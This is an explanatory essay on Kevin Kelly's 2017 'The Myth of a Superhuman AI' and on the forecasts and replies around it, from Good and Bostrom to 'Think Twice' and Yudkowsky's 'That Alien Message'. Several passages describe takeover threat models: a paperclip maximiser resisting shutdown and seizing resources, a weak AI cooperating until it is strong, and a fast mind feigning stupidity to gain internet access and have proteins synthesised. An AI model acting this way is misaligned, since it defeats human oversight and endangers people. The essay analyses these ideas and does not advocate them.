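# Kevin Kelly's "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) and the replies to it

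## The forecasts the essay answered, 1965 to early 2017

"The Myth of a Superhuman AI" is an essay that Kevin Kelly published on 25 April 2017 in Backchannel, a technology publication then owned by *Wired* magazine. By then, some well-known scientists and businessmen were warning that machines might become far more intelligent than people and take over the world, or drive humanity extinct. Kelly answered that this expectation rests on five assumptions that lack evidence, and likened it to a religious belief. People who take the danger seriously wrote replies, and the dispute has continued while AI has changed a great deal.

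Kelly edited the *Whole Earth Review* and then became the founding executive editor of *Wired*. He writes about technology but doesn't build it. He is mostly enthusiastic about it, and even in this essay he predicts that AI will "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the century.

Kelly attacked forecasts of superintelligence, meaning a system that far outperforms humans at nearly all the mental work that matters. These forecasts began about half a century before his essay.

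### Good's argument

The worry that machines would take control is slightly older than the argument for it. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had begun to think, and that people should expect them to take control. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a specific mechanism, first in 1959 and then in a widely cited paper.

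Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Those machines would then design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

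Later writers kept Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for the forecast that machines able to improve AI would build better ones, in a loop that quickly leaves humans behind. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) start the loop at AI of roughly human level, lower than Good did, and end it at systems whose abilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole.

Good (1962) had sketched a route to the first such machine in an earlier piece. The first step, which he took to be the main difficulty, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and, for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton". Its builders would educate that machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The sketch already orders intelligence from lizard to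 genius, with the top levels close together.

The first step of the 1965 argument is close to true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at all intellectual work beats them at designing machines. But the premises don't specify how much better each machine is than its designer, or how long the designing takes. If the first machine needs ten years to produce a successor and each later one needs half as long as the one before it, the total time never exceeds twenty years, however many generations there are. If instead every generation takes ten years and each gain is half the size of the last, ability still rises but levels off below a ceiling, which would not be an explosion. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't rule out this second case.

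He also attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but he did not dwell on what would happen if it were not. He opened the paper with the opposite fear, because he thought that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

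### Vinge, Kurzweil and the singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, named the forecast and predicted a much darker outcome in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He quoted Good at length but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees", and that the physical extinction of humanity was one possible outcome.

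Vinge used "singularity" for the point when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades earlier, though Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress. To explain why the change should be so quick, Vinge compared thinking with evolution. In natural selection, the test of a design is whether the animal lives or dies. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests even faster would differ from humans roughly as much as humans differ from other animals.

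Vinge described four ways the event could happen: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based his timing on the steady growth of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop, one minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power, while another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. If the second group was right, he acknowledged, the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than those computers, and the singularity might never come. In 1993 he also distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human": a human-like mind that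 runs faster, and a mind of a better kind. He remarked that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years might still produce no human insight.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later became a director of engineering at Google, put dates on the forecast. He based them on exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals, a pattern he traced through the history of computing. He predicted that machines would match human intelligence in 2029, and shortly before Kelly's essay appeared he told Kelly that he was still comfortable with that date. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives 2045 for the singularity itself. Kurzweil shared Vinge's confidence that the singularity was coming but little of his dread. He expected people to merge with their machines, and he looked forward to it.

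### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought these forecasts to a wide public. It was an unlikely best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) noted. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it to his followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016) traced the alarming headlines of the period largely to Bostrom's influence.

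Bostrom's routes to superintelligence overlap with Vinge's. Engineers might build an AI of an entirely new design, or they might emulate a human brain on other hardware and then speed it up. He also considered genetic enhancement, brain-machine interfaces and large networks of people and computers, but he expected machines to surpass biological brains in the end. A computer can grow larger than a skull would allow, and its owners can copy or edit its software, which nobody can do with a brain.

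Bostrom drew intelligence as a graph with a single dimension, a line on which every mind could be ranked from less to more intelligent. Kelly describes it as running from a small animal at the low end to a genius at the high end. Bostrom took the point of the graph from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. People think of the village idiot and Einstein as far apart because they compare humans only with other humans. On a line that also includes a mouse and leaves room above Einstein, the two men stand almost side by side. The line therefore supports a claim about speed, that an AI might take decades to climb as far as the village idiot and then very little time to pass Einstein.

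For the speed of the climb Bostrom had a rough formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the design effort going into it (he calls this optimization power) divided by how hard the system is to improve (its recalcitrance):

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

While humans do all the designing, the effort in the top of the fraction grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work, the effort grows with the system's own intelligence. If improvement gets no harder, growth is exponential. If improvement gets harder in step with intelligence, the two cancel and growth is only linear. Bostrom had named the quantities missing from Good's argument, but nobody had measured either. He thought a slow transition lasting decades was improbable.

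Bostrom's case for danger uses two theses from his earlier paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. If this is right, high intelligence does not guarantee that a machine would work out what is good and then do it. The second, instrumental convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same few things are useful for almost any purpose.

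Bostrom's well-known example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can't make any if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More metal, money and computing power mean more paperclips, so it has a reason to acquire them, including whatever people need to live, even if it hates no one. If it is also far more capable than the people trying to stop it, they will fail. Watching how it behaves beforehand may not help much, since a system that knows it is still weak has good reason to cooperate until it no longer needs to.

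The two theses show only that a very capable system could have a disastrous goal, and why that would matter. They do not show that engineers would give it one. For that, Bostrom argued separately that human values are very hard to specify and that harmless-sounding instructions can be terrible if taken literally. A reader can accept both theses and still think that careful engineers would avoid giving a system such a goal.

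### Possibility, speed and danger

The forecasts from Good to Bostrom mix three claims, each of which can be true or false without the others. The claim of possibility is that people could build a machine that is superhuman across the board. The claim of danger is that such a machine would threaten humanity. The claim of speed is that it will come fast, which can mean either that human-level AI is only a few years off or that the step from human level to far beyond it will be short. Vinge and Kurzweil gave calendar dates. Good's loop and Bostrom's formula are about the length of the step, so their soundness doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

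Kurzweil accepted that superhuman AI was possible and would come soon, but he was cheerful about the result. The author Sam Harris argued at a conference in January 2017 that such AI could be dangerous even if it did not come soon. According to Big Think, a popular science and ideas website, Harris said that people find it consoling to hear that the machine is 50 or 100 years away, but that this assumes they know how long it takes to build one safely. Refuting Kurzweil's dates therefore does not answer Harris's worry.

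### The panel of nine

The panel Harris was speaking on is almost certainly the one Kelly describes at the start of his essay. Kelly wrote that at a recent conference on these issues, which he did not name, nine of "the most informed gurus on AI" all agreed that superhuman intelligence was "inevitable and not far away". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, had held its Beneficial AI meeting at Asilomar in California that January. The schedule that Conn (2017) posted for the institute in *Beneficial AI 2017* has exactly one panel of nine, on the afternoon of 7 January, in a session on whether superintelligence was science or fiction. The panellists were Bostrom, Musk, Kurzweil, Harris, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder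 of Skype.

"Inevitable" is a fair but slightly overstated summary of the panel's answers. The fullest written account, Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think About Better-Than-Human Artificial Intelligence*, reports that all nine panelists thought superintelligence was possible. When asked whether it would actually happen, Bostrom said "probably," Musk joked, and the others said yes, though Harris added that a catastrophe might prevent it. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) reports that every member answered yes and that Musk only pretended to disagree.

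"Not far away" is harder to find in accounts of the panel. According to Marketing AI Institute, the panel's estimates of days and years were for the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, and the panellists disagreed about its length. Musk's "matter of days" begins when a machine equals the cleverest human, whenever that may be. Big Think doesn't clearly separate this gap from the time until superintelligence arrives. It gives a range of "days to years" just after saying that superintelligence was only a matter of time, so a reader could easily think it was due soon. One later account supports Kelly. In *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, the activist Rufo Guerreschi says that all the panellists agreed superintelligence "may be just years or a decade away". But this is a personal blog post arguing for international regulation, the other accounts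 report no such agreement, and "may be" is weaker than Kelly's wording.

Selman told the panel that AI would pass human ability in a number of areas but not in all of them at the same time, which is close to Kelly's view.

The nine did not represent AI researchers in general. Musk and Tallinn were among the conference's sponsors, and fewer than half of the panel worked on AI for a living. The workshop before the main meeting had held a panel on whether self-improving AI would take off fast, slowly or not at all, so the question was open even among those attending. The year before, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on a different Asilomar panel, had surveyed a broader group. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its Fellows on his behalf when they expected superintelligence, meaning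 an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, more than nine in ten said it was over 25 years away or would never come.

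## The 2008 argument that thinking alone cannot speed up discovery, and its first answer

In *Thinkism* (2008), a post of 29 September on his blog, The Technium, Kelly told readers they need not worry about the singularity in their lifetimes. He thought people would probably build a machine smarter than themselves, but he did not expect it to make discoveries as fast as it could think, because discoveries also need experiments, which take time. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He used the argument again in the 2017 essay, against the last of the five assumptions he disputed.

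### The scenario Kelly attacked

Kelly took his example from "Why Work Toward the Singularity", an essay by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian non-profit that studied safe advanced AI. In the passage he quoted, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does, so anyone who could predict the folding could design proteins as machine parts. The AI then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins. When mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machinery.

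Kelly objected that this confuses intelligence with work. The institute's essay also said that humans could probably solve the same difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them. To Kelly, this showed that the essay treated thinking as the only thing missing.

That is a little unfair to the scenario, which includes two days of physical work, most of its total length. The scenario is weaker in having the AI place only one order, which succeeds. Kelly includes "having failures" in his list of what a mind must do besides think. If the first proteins fail to assemble, the AI has to order more, and each new attempt takes another two days. Fifty attempts would take more than three months, however fast the AI thinks in between.

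Some people who expected a singularity acknowledged such limits. *Singularity Analysis*, an early text on self-improving AI, said that self-improvement could get stuck, quite possibly at human level. It predicted that the AI's computing power would rise sharply only once the AI could advance technology itself, for instance by solving protein folding.

Kelly's own examples came from biology and physics. He wrote that nobody will find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. No AI could produce working nuclear fusion in a day by thinking about past experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, the huge machine that smashes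 particles together. Kelly expected fast computer simulations of cells to help, but somebody would still have to check them against real cells, which cannot be sped up.

These delays have different causes. A cell's metabolism runs at a natural pace, while a collider takes years because people have to design, pay for and build it. A cleverer designer might save some of that time.

In the same 2008 post, Kelly granted that superhuman AI was possible and disputed only how soon its results would follow. He saw nothing in "the composition of the universe, or our minds" that would prevent people from making a machine as smart as themselves and probably, though he was less sure, a smarter one. He bet that it would emerge from Google and thought it might well do so long before 2045. He had "no doubt" that it would speed up science, and he expected it to ask questions that no human would ask. But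 he ruled out instant discovery in "the minute, hour, day or year" after its arrival. He made no separate argument about danger, and his advice that "you can relax" assumes that slow results are safe.

Kelly ended *Thinkism* by calling the singularity an illusion that is always near and never arrives. This was the theme of an earlier essay of his, and *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) had already replied to it. Kurzweil wrote that the word did not refer to a point where growth becomes infinite, and he compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside. Kelly's last prediction in *Thinkism* is fairly close to this view. He thought people would one day look back on benefits they had not foreseen and decide that those had been the singularity.

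### How much data a conclusion needs

*Think Twice* (2013) answers Kelly's post at length. It is apparently by Michael Anissimov, a writer on the singularity, though a repost of 31 January 2013 has no byline. The answer reprints part of the 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, so it came more than three years after Kelly's post. It divides the dispute into two questions: how hard it is for a given mind to reach a given conclusion from given data, and whether anyone can run experiments faster than people are used to.

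On the first question, the author collected inventions that came long after people had the means to make them. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until 1665. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device with about thirty gears that showed the positions of the sun, moon and planets, and nobody built anything as complex for 1,400 years. An old Indian text describes inoculation against smallpox, but vaccination began only in 1796. If people had all the parts and lacked only the idea, a cleverer mind could have made these inventions centuries earlier.

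The balloon is the best of these cases, because the idea is simple and the materials are little more than cloth and fire. The others are weaker. Edward Jenner's vaccine depended on the observation that people who had caught cowpox did not catch smallpox, and he had to test it on a child. Microscopes needed clear glass and careful grinding, which craftsmen improved through practice. The author admits that ancient Greece may have been too small or unstable to go on making complex gears. Some of the dates are also wrong. The author dates the Indian text to the "8th century" in one sentence and to about 750 BC in the next, which could change the delay by some 1,500 years. Lenses became widespread in 1280, so the wait for the discovery of cells was 385 years, not "almost 500".

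Even the balloon example doesn't refute Kelly's examples, because the balloon's inventors combined things people already knew about. Kelly was writing about facts nobody knows, such as how cells age.

The author next cites a face recognition study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information. One bit can settle one yes-or-no question, so twenty well-chosen bits are enough to pick one face out of a million. But the participants could pick out Napoleon only because they had seen pictures of him before. A mind can infer a lot from a small amount of data when it already knows what the possible answers look like, but Kelly was asking how it gets that knowledge.

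Einstein is a better example for the author's side. He worked out special relativity while he was a patent clerk, using theory and measurements that other people had published, and ran no new experiments for it. That is more than one would expect from Kelly's remark about physicists without a collider. When the author posted a link to *Think Twice* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, one reader suggested that an AI could read and combine far more existing research than any person can, without new experiments. The author liked the point but asked for examples of breakthroughs made this way.

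*Think Twice* also suggests there may be undiscovered methods of thinking as valuable as the scientific method, which would let a better mind learn more from every fact. The author thinks the Greeks might have reached an industrial revolution within a century or two if they had had the scientific method. That may be so, but much of what Francis Bacon recommended in 1620 was to stop relying on contemplation and do more experiments.

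### General relativity from a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published slightly before Kelly's post, makes the boldest claim about how much a mind could learn from little data. The story is set in a world much like this one, except that the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, at one bit per second. After about seven weeks people have roughly four million bits, and they spend years figuring out that these may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later and lets them start working out the physics of that space. Eventually they conclude that their universe is probably a simulation on an alien computer, and that the senders are rather stupid aliens.

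The humans also pretend to be stupid. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, order the aliens' equivalent of proteins from laboratories, and persuade someone to mix them. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens. The humans stand for a fast AI and the aliens for us, so the ending is the Singularity Institute's scenario from the AI's point of view.

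Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not be the favourite hypothesis. He accepted that data limits what anyone can learn, since one more bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit is very high, because ten bits could in principle reduce a thousand equally likely possibilities to one, and a single webcam frame can contain millions of bits.

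In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that most of those bits would be useless. After seeing 2,000 frames of a falling apple, a mind learns almost nothing from the next one. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against Newton's law that masses attract each other, because they fall down and not towards each other. They do attract each other, but according to the post, the attraction would move them only about the width of an atom in ten seconds. The true distance is about ten times larger. That doesn't affect the argument, because a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls it.

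To measure such a weak pull, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. Telling Einstein's theory apart from Newton's took still finer measurements, including centuries of telescope observations of Mercury. The post invites readers to try the exercise on pictures of an apple and some grass. Near the end, titotal reveals that both pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

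Part of this disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. He wrote only that the AI would consider general relativity, while titotal explicitly interpreted him as claiming that the AI would think it fairly likely. A mind that went through all the simple mathematical laws would presumably reach general relativity eventually, but it couldn't rely on the theory until the measurements gave it a reason to prefer that theory to the others. titotal did agree that an AI with the same measurements as human physicists could find the laws "way, way faster" than they did.

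The plot of *That Alien Message* does not rely on the webcam claim. Its humans read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. But they still need the aliens' laboratories, and an alien to mix the vials. This makes the plot much closer to Kelly's view than the webcam claim is.

### Can experiments go faster?

The second question in *Think Twice* bears more directly on Kelly's argument. The author cites the Second World War, which supposedly produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers in six years. The author estimates that innovation was three to four times faster than in a similar period before the war, and attributes this to more money, more scientists, harder work and close collaboration. An AI could have all of these, since it could acquire resources, copy itself, work without rest and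 exchange results electronically.

The figure of three to four is a guess, as the author more or less admits. Some of the inventions were also older than the war. Britain had working radar stations before it began, and a German jet aircraft first flew a few days before the invasion of Poland. A large part of the money went into physical work such as the Manhattan Project's factories. The war shows that enough money and urgency can shorten physical work. But a threefold or fourfold gain is far smaller than the gain needed for nanotechnology in two days, and Kelly himself hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly.

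*Think Twice* then lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, run many at once, use less material, and choose better experiments.

The author gives the least support for running each experiment faster. Chemists might be able to build networks of reactions that imitate a cell but work more quickly, or an AI might simulate the cell. Once experiments have confirmed part of a model, an AI could use that part very quickly, much as engineers design a bridge by calculation. But the author agrees with Kelly that somebody has to check the model against the real system first. It was an open question whether biology would ever be as calculable as bridge design.

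Running many experiments at once is the best documented of the four. Drug researchers already use robots for this, and the author describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using only 23 billionths of a litre of each. Such a machine helps a lot when researchers have a long list of things to try, but much less when they need the result of one experiment to plan the next. Adding more cages also doesn't shorten a two-year study of ageing in mice.

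Smaller experiments can be quicker too. To study falling bodies, the author suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall of a hundredth of a millimetre takes about a thousandth of a second, compared with more than three seconds from the tower, so the claim that thousands of the small experiments would fit into the time of one large one is about right. But some experiments can't be shrunk, because particle physicists need larger machines to study smaller things and a medical trial needs whole patients.

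Choosing better experiments is the most important idea in the reply, because it would save time without speeding up the cells being studied. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If each experiment takes a month and has to wait for the one before it, the work would take ten months instead of 83 years. But neither *Think Twice* nor Kelly, who thought science would need "tons and tons of data", gave evidence on whether such a saving is possible.

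The author applies a similar idea to ageing. Kelly assumed that researchers must first understand how the body works, but they might need to understand much less if they could repair the damage of ageing faster than it builds up. That is a fair criticism, although researchers would still have to wait to see whether the repaired animals lived longer.

A reader on LessWrong thought immortality was a distraction, and the author replied that Kelly had brought it up. The author cautiously argues that nobody knows whether a superintelligence could soon give people indefinite lifespans, so high confidence either way is a mistake. But by the end of *Think Twice*, the author claims that superintelligences will "predictably" outpace human timelines, and none of the evidence in between justifies this new confidence.

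The long passage from Muehlhauser and Salamon does little to answer the argument that thinking alone cannot speed up discovery. It lists seven advantages an AI would have over a human thinker: more computing power, faster internal communication, longer chains of reasoning, easy copying, easy editing, copies that share goals, and greater rationality. All seven are advantages in thinking and in organising thinkers. Kelly had already allowed for a machine that thinks better than people, and none of the seven makes an experiment finish sooner.

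The same is true of the reply's most striking number, a mind ten million times faster than a human one. The author gets this number by comparing a neuron, which fires about 200 times a second, with a computer chip, which runs two billion cycles a second. This comparison doesn't measure how fast either one thinks, but even if the number is right, the two-day wait for the proteins would feel to such a mind like about 55,000 years. It could do a great deal of planning while it waited, but the proteins would still take two days to arrive.

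### The share of research that is waiting

One reader on LessWrong made the general point that as civilisation speeds up, its slowest parts will hold it back. The reader's example was the Large Hadron Collider, since particle accelerators have had nothing like the steady doubling of computer power.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. The numbers are only an illustration. Let f be the share of research time that goes on physical waiting, and suppose that thinking becomes s times faster. The waiting takes as long as before, while the thinking shrinks from 1 − f to (1 − f)/s. The research as a whole then speeds up by

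speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs in which only some of the work can go faster. If a ten-year project is half thinking and half waiting, making the thinking ten times faster shortens the project to five and a half years. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still last five years, so faster thinking can at most double the pace. If waiting is only one twentieth of the project, the minimum is six months, and faster thinking can increase the pace at most twentyfold.

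| Share of waiting (f) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Unlimited thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 9.6 | 167 | 200 |

Kelly's argument holds only if f is large and stays large. In that case, the seven advantages of AI hardly matter, because they increase only s, and at f = 0.5 a tenfold increase in s already gives nearly all the possible gain. The better parts of *Think Twice* try to show that f could be smaller. In the ten-year project, an AI that needed one experiment where people need a hundred would cut five years of waiting to about 18 days. Measured against the original ten years, f would fall from 0.5 to 0.005, and the limit would rise from 2 to 200.

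Neither side estimated f, which has no single value because it varies by field. A mathematician waits for almost nothing, while someone who studies human ageing may wait decades for results. Kelly chose problems with long waits, and his opponent chose inventions that, if the history is right, needed only someone to think of them. Protein folding involves both thinking and waiting, because predicting a structure is a calculation but the data behind it come from laboratories. DeepMind's AlphaFold later made it a real test of the argument.

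Kelly's advice to relax doesn't follow even if waiting for experiments does limit discovery. A twentyfold speed-up is far from instant, but it would still fit a century of research into five years. And an AI might do a lot of harm without discovering anything new about nature. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans need about half an hour of alien time to study the aliens' psychology and talk their way onto the internet, and five more minutes to learn how the network works. Persuasion and hacking involve very little waiting for slow processes such as cell growth. One LessWrong reader objected that an AI able to transform the world would not necessarily do it. That is true, but whether it would depends on the AI's goals, not on how long experiments take.

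## The essay of April 2017 and its five claims

In 2017, Kelly went further than he had in *Thinkism* and doubted that anyone would build a superhuman AI at all. He wrote that people at his talks on AI most often asked whether computers would become so smart that they would take all the jobs and resources and humans would go extinct. He thought they asked sincerely, partly because Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others he considered very smart believed it could happen.

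Kelly first published the essay in Backchannel as *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), with the subtitle "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". Two days later he posted a copy on his blog, The Technium, titled only *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). Near the start he lists five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman intelligence will arise soon. He answers them with five claims of his own, which he calls "heresies" and thinks have more evidence behind them.

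| | Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| 2 | People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| 3 | People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials |
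| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence can solve most of humanity's problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

### The reasoning behind each counter-claim

Kelly supports the first counter-claim mostly with examples from zoology. He reproduces a circular family tree by the biologist David Hillis that puts every living species on the outer rim, because each has some three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. Humans share the rim with cockroaches, ferns and bacteria, and no species is at the top. Kelly thinks intelligence has no single ranking either, and says there is no scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by it. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is better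 than anyone at arithmetic. He expects AI to develop as machinery has. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

The second counter-claim relies on the engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension of a design at once. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs passably but none of them very well. Kelly argues that a mind that tries to do everything will likewise do each task worse than a specialised mind. He applies the argument to the human mind too. Because evolution shaped it for survival on one planet, he places it in a corner of the space of possible minds rather than at the centre.

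On the third claim, Kelly discusses the Church-Turing hypothesis, by which he means that all computation above a certain threshold is equivalent, given unlimited memory and time. Believers conclude that a silicon machine could run a human mind. Kelly replies that no real computer has unlimited memory or time, and that two very different machines will not do the same thinking at the same speed, so only brain-like tissue can produce very human-like thought. He adds that the closer engineers get to real brain tissue, the more cost-effective it is to have a baby, which takes nine months.

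Kelly's fourth argument is that reason is probably finite, by analogy with temperature, space, time and speed, which are all finite as far as science knows. He asks why people assume that the limit is far above them, when it could be at the human level or only slightly higher. In a separate argument about growth, he reports that the AI experts he consulted told him they had no measure of intelligence and that its growth was not exponential anyway. Kurzweil wrote to him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly took this to mean that effort was growing exponentially but results were not. He expects many new kinds of mind rather than a single runaway one, something like the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian explosion about 540 million years ago.

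The fifth counter-claim draws on laboratory practice and largely repeats Kelly's 2008 argument that experiments take time. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* adds that simulations run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. More importantly, Kelly extends his criticism of "thinkism" to the design of AI itself. In his most direct answer to Good's intelligence explosion, he argues that inventing a better mind takes experiments, data and trial and error, so a clever machine could not design a cleverer one by thinking alone.

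### Where the two lists come apart

The assumption and counter-claim in the first row of the table are compatible. The assumption is about exponential progress and the counter-claim is about dimensions, but a machine could have a hundred separate abilities that each double every year. Kelly argues against exponential progress under the fourth counter-claim, which is supposed to be about limits. Exponential growth and limits are also separate questions, since a quantity can double for decades before it reaches a ceiling.

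Kelly argues at greatest length against the belief that intelligence forms a single scale on which every mind has a place, but that belief isn't one of the five assumptions. Both statements in the third row could be true, because engineers might be able to make human intelligence in silicon but find it very expensive. Most of Kelly's reasoning there is about speed, and only a few lines are about cost. The fifth assumption is that AI can solve most problems, while he mainly argues that it can't do so quickly.

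None of the ten statements is about what an AI would want. Kelly had addressed that in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He called a machine that made bad decisions "an engineering problem" and said people would reprogram it. He thought an AI was very unlikely to lock its makers out, since it was unclear what it would gain. Bostrom had argued that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. The 2017 essay mentions Bostrom only for drawing intelligence as a line.

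### From "smarter than us" to "meaningless"

Kelly had believed in many kinds of mind for at least ten years, and for most of that time he also believed that some could be smarter than humans. *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a February 2007 post on The Technium, already contains the maxim about trade-offs and a list of 29 kinds of mind. In it, Kelly also predicts that many artificial minds will be "general intelligences, some superior to our mind in many ways". This prediction conflicts with the second counter-claim and is hard to reconcile with the first.

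In September 2008, the month of *Thinkism*, Kelly compared the possible kinds of intelligence to a landscape of hills, where a mind could climb to the top of one hill and be unable to cross to a higher one. He wrote in The Technium's *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences* that intelligence grows in many dimensions. But he also asked whether people are clever enough to make something smarter than themselves, and treated this as a sensible question with an unknown answer. He did not yet think, as he later did, that these many dimensions make "smarter than humans" meaningless.

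That December Kelly began to lose interest in the question. The Technium's *What Comes After Minds?* (2008) compares a brain with a watermelon to show how hard complexity is to measure. The 2017 essay makes the same point with a cucumber and a Boeing 747. In a passage from the post that Battelle Media (2008) quoted, Kelly thought bigger and faster minds were probably on the way, but he preferred to imagine a "rainforest of minds" of many types. A few weeks later, he answered the 2009 question from Edge, a website that puts a question to scientists and writers each year. He said that AI "need not be super-human" to change everything, and that its greatest benefit would come from thinking differently from people.

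By the time of *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (Kelly, 2015), another Edge answer, Kelly had decided that human thinking "is not general at all". He reused much of this text in his book *The Inevitable* (2016). *Why we need to create AI* (Kelly, 2017), an excerpt from the book, says people will almost certainly manufacture an alien intelligence within 200 years, and that its strangeness will matter more than its speed or power. Kelly was still comfortable calling a machine "smarter" as long as he could say in what way. The excerpt introduces a list of minds with the phrase "ways that a machine might be smarter than us". In a talk from the same period, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, he rejected the single scale as "completely wrong" and then told the audience that a calculator was smarter than they were in arithmetic.

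The 2017 essay repeats whole passages of *Thinkism*, Kelly's 2008 post on The Technium, but two small edits show how his views had changed. In one, he puts "smarter-than-human AI" in quotation marks and adds "so-called" before it. In the other, he concedes more than before by changing "hopefully" to "certainly" in his prediction that discovery will speed up a great deal.

The essay's own list of 26 possible minds also uses the old vocabulary. It includes a general problem-solving mind, and a mind that can create a greater mind, which then creates a still greater one. The second is close to the intelligence explosion, and "greater" makes no sense unless minds can be ranked in some way.

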